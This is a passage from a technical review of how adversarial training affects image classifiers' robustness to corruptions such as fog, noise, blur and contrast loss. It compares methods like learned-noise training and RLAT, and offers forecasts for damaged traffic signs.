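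- They put a filter in front of a network to remove high frequencies. Accuracy under defocus blur rose from 84.6% to 90.6%, but accuracy in fog fell from 90.0% to 81.9% and under contrast loss from 82.3% to 69.2%.

The filter experiment is the most persuasive of these, because it reproduces both the gains and the losses without any adversarial training. But the account predicts that adversarial training should help with noise and blur, whereas in the ResNet-50 results from Rusak's group, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 8.8 points under Gaussian noise and 17.3 under defocus blur. Lower clean accuracy explains part of this, but under defocus blur the adversarially trained network kept only 35% of its clean accuracy, compared with 51% for the ordinary network, so something else must have contributed.

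Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequencies as fog, expecting it to help, but accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because so much of the information in photographs is in the low ones.

The size of the brightness differences may matter as much as their frequency. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can lower one area by 8 levels and raise its neighbour by 8, which wipes out a difference of 16. Adversarial training therefore discourages the network from relying on differences that small. At 10% contrast, a rim and a field that were 160 levels apart differ by only 16. This would explain why accuracy at low contrast falls steadily as the budget grows. It could also explain why the fog-like noise failed, since it trained the network to ignore faint, broad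 differences, and real fog left only those.

Some training methods avoid at least part of these losses. In tests by Yin's group, AutoAugment, which trains on a varied mix of image operations, reached 94.6% accuracy in fog and 95.3% under reduced contrast, even without its brightness and contrast operations. In tests by Kireev's group, AdvProp, a form of adversarial training that keeps separate internal statistics for clean and adversarial images, reached 88.2% in fog, almost the same as ordinary training, but still lost 7.8 points under reduced contrast.

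### Adversarial training aimed at corruptions

Since ordinary adversarial training fits corruptions poorly, both groups changed what the simulated attacker may do. Rusak's group let it choose only a type of noise:

1. A small network, the generator, turns random numbers into noise. It treats each pixel separately, so it can't form a pattern across the image.
2. Training adjusts the generator until its noise does the classifier as much harm as possible at a fixed total strength.
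3. The classifier trains on batches of 50% clean images, 30% images with the current noise and 20% images with noise from earlier versions of the generator.
4. At regular intervals, a new generator starts from scratch, so the classifier meets many kinds of noise.

A PGD attacker picks the most harmful change for every pixel of one image. The generator sets only the distribution from which each pixel's change is randomly drawn, so most of the changes' effects still cancel out. The table compares the result with other training methods for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, in per cent. The L∞ budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of a brightness level.

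| Training | All 15 corruptions | Without noise | L₂ attack, 0.12 | L∞ attack, 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2 | 42.3 | 41.1 | 18.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 49.4 | 47.1 | 49.0 | 28.1 |
| Learned noise | 51.1 | 47.7 | 50.1 | 28.6 |
| Pixel adversarial training | 29.1 | 32.0 | 58.1 | 58.5 |

Learned noise improved corruption accuracy by 12 points with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but plain Gaussian noise produced most of that gain. On the 12 corruptions other than noise, learning the noise added only 0.6 points. In fog, the network trained with learned noise was about 44% accurate, two points below the ordinary network. Letting the noise generator form 3×3-pixel patterns raised accuracy in snow from 36% to 39%, probably because the patterns look a little like snowflakes.

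The last two columns also show some transfer in the other direction, since noise training gained eight to ten points under these very weak attacks. Laugros's group could not have seen this benefit because their attacks used larger perturbations.

Kireev and colleagues instead changed the measure of distance, starting from LPIPS, which runs two images through a neural network and compares the activations in its inner layers. Two images can differ at many pixels and still be close in LPIPS if the network represents them similarly. Finding the most harmful image within a given LPIPS distance is slow, so the group dropped the requirement that the altered activations come from a real image. Their method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), uses one gradient step to add small harmful changes directly to the input and several inner layers. Training took 1.8 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with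 0.8 for ordinary training and 9.4 for an earlier LPIPS method.

RLAT reaches 84.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 48.8% on corrupted ImageNet-100, slightly more than L₂ training on both. The CIFAR-10 gain comes almost entirely from the noise corruptions. On the other 12 corruptions, RLAT averages 84.0%, compared with 83.8% for L₂ training and 80.1% for ordinary training. Adding Gaussian noise to half of the training images, a much simpler method, does equally well at 83.9%. RLAT is still less accurate than ordinary training on fog and contrast, at 76.7% and 62.6%.

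When Kireev's group added noise to every training image, accuracy across all 15 corruptions was 80.5%, compared with 85.0% when only some of the images were noisy. Accuracy was lower because the network had adapted to one strength of noise and did worse at weaker ones.

RLAT is more useful when combined with other methods. Adding it to AugMix raised accuracy from 86.6% to 88.5% on CIFAR-10-C and from 52.3% to 54.8% on corrupted ImageNet-100. For a sign classifier, combining varied image augmentations with adversarial training that uses a small perturbation budget is therefore more promising than adversarial training alone.

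### Predictions for haze, fading, spatter and dirt on signs

The frequency account predicts how adversarial training will affect robustness to each kind of sign damage, provided the training perturbations are large enough to shift the network away from fine detail.

| Damage | Main change in the crop | Forecast for adversarial training | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haze | Lower contrast and a broad grey gradient | Lower accuracy | One test on signs, with the opposite result |
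| Fading | Paler colours over large areas, black strokes intact | Lower accuracy where signs differ mainly in colour | Prediction, with indirect support |
| Spatter | Spots with sharp edges | Gain with fine droplets, little or none with large splashes | Prediction |
| Lens dirt | Wide, out-of-focus smudges | Lower accuracy | Prediction |

In the CURE-TSR experiments by Robey's group, pixel adversarial training raised accuracy in the heaviest haze by about six points. Both networks had trained on mild haze, and the dataset's haze filter also blurs the picture, so the test doesn't isolate the loss of contrast. Still, the result is a reason to check whether the fog results from photographs hold for traffic signs before applying them. The same training lowered accuracy on decolorized signs by about 14 points, which fits the forecast for fading, though decolorization only roughly approximates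 it.

The expected effect of fading also depends on which explanation is right. If adversarial training mainly discourages a network from using small differences, moderate fading should do little extra harm. A red rim that has bleached until it is 60 levels from the white field is still far above the 16 levels that an 8/255 attack can erase. If frequency matters instead, the network's accuracy should fall anyway, because the rim is a broad feature. Bleaching the rim in steps and testing networks trained at several attack budgets would distinguish the two explanations.

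For spatter and dirt, frequency describes only part of the damage, because a large splash can also hide a digit completely.

Input size could change all of these forecasts. In a 32×32 crop, digit strokes and the gaps between them are each about 3 pixels wide, a spacing that would repeat roughly five times across the image. The finest pattern the crop can hold repeats 16 times. Enlarging the crop to 224×224 keeps the digit spacing at five repeats but raises the finest possible pattern to 112. A network with the larger input can therefore discard most fine detail and keep the digits, while one with the smaller input can discard much less before losing them. Adversarial training might therefore reduce accuracy on speed limits more at 32×32 than at 224×224.

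Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that a network's sensitivity to different frequencies depends on its dataset, architecture and training method. Signs have flat colours and sharp edges, unlike most photographs, so a sign classifier may be sensitive to different frequencies from other image classifiers even before adversarial training. Adding one wave pattern at a time to GTSRB images, as Yin's group did with CIFAR-10, would show which frequencies affect the classifier before and after adversarial training.
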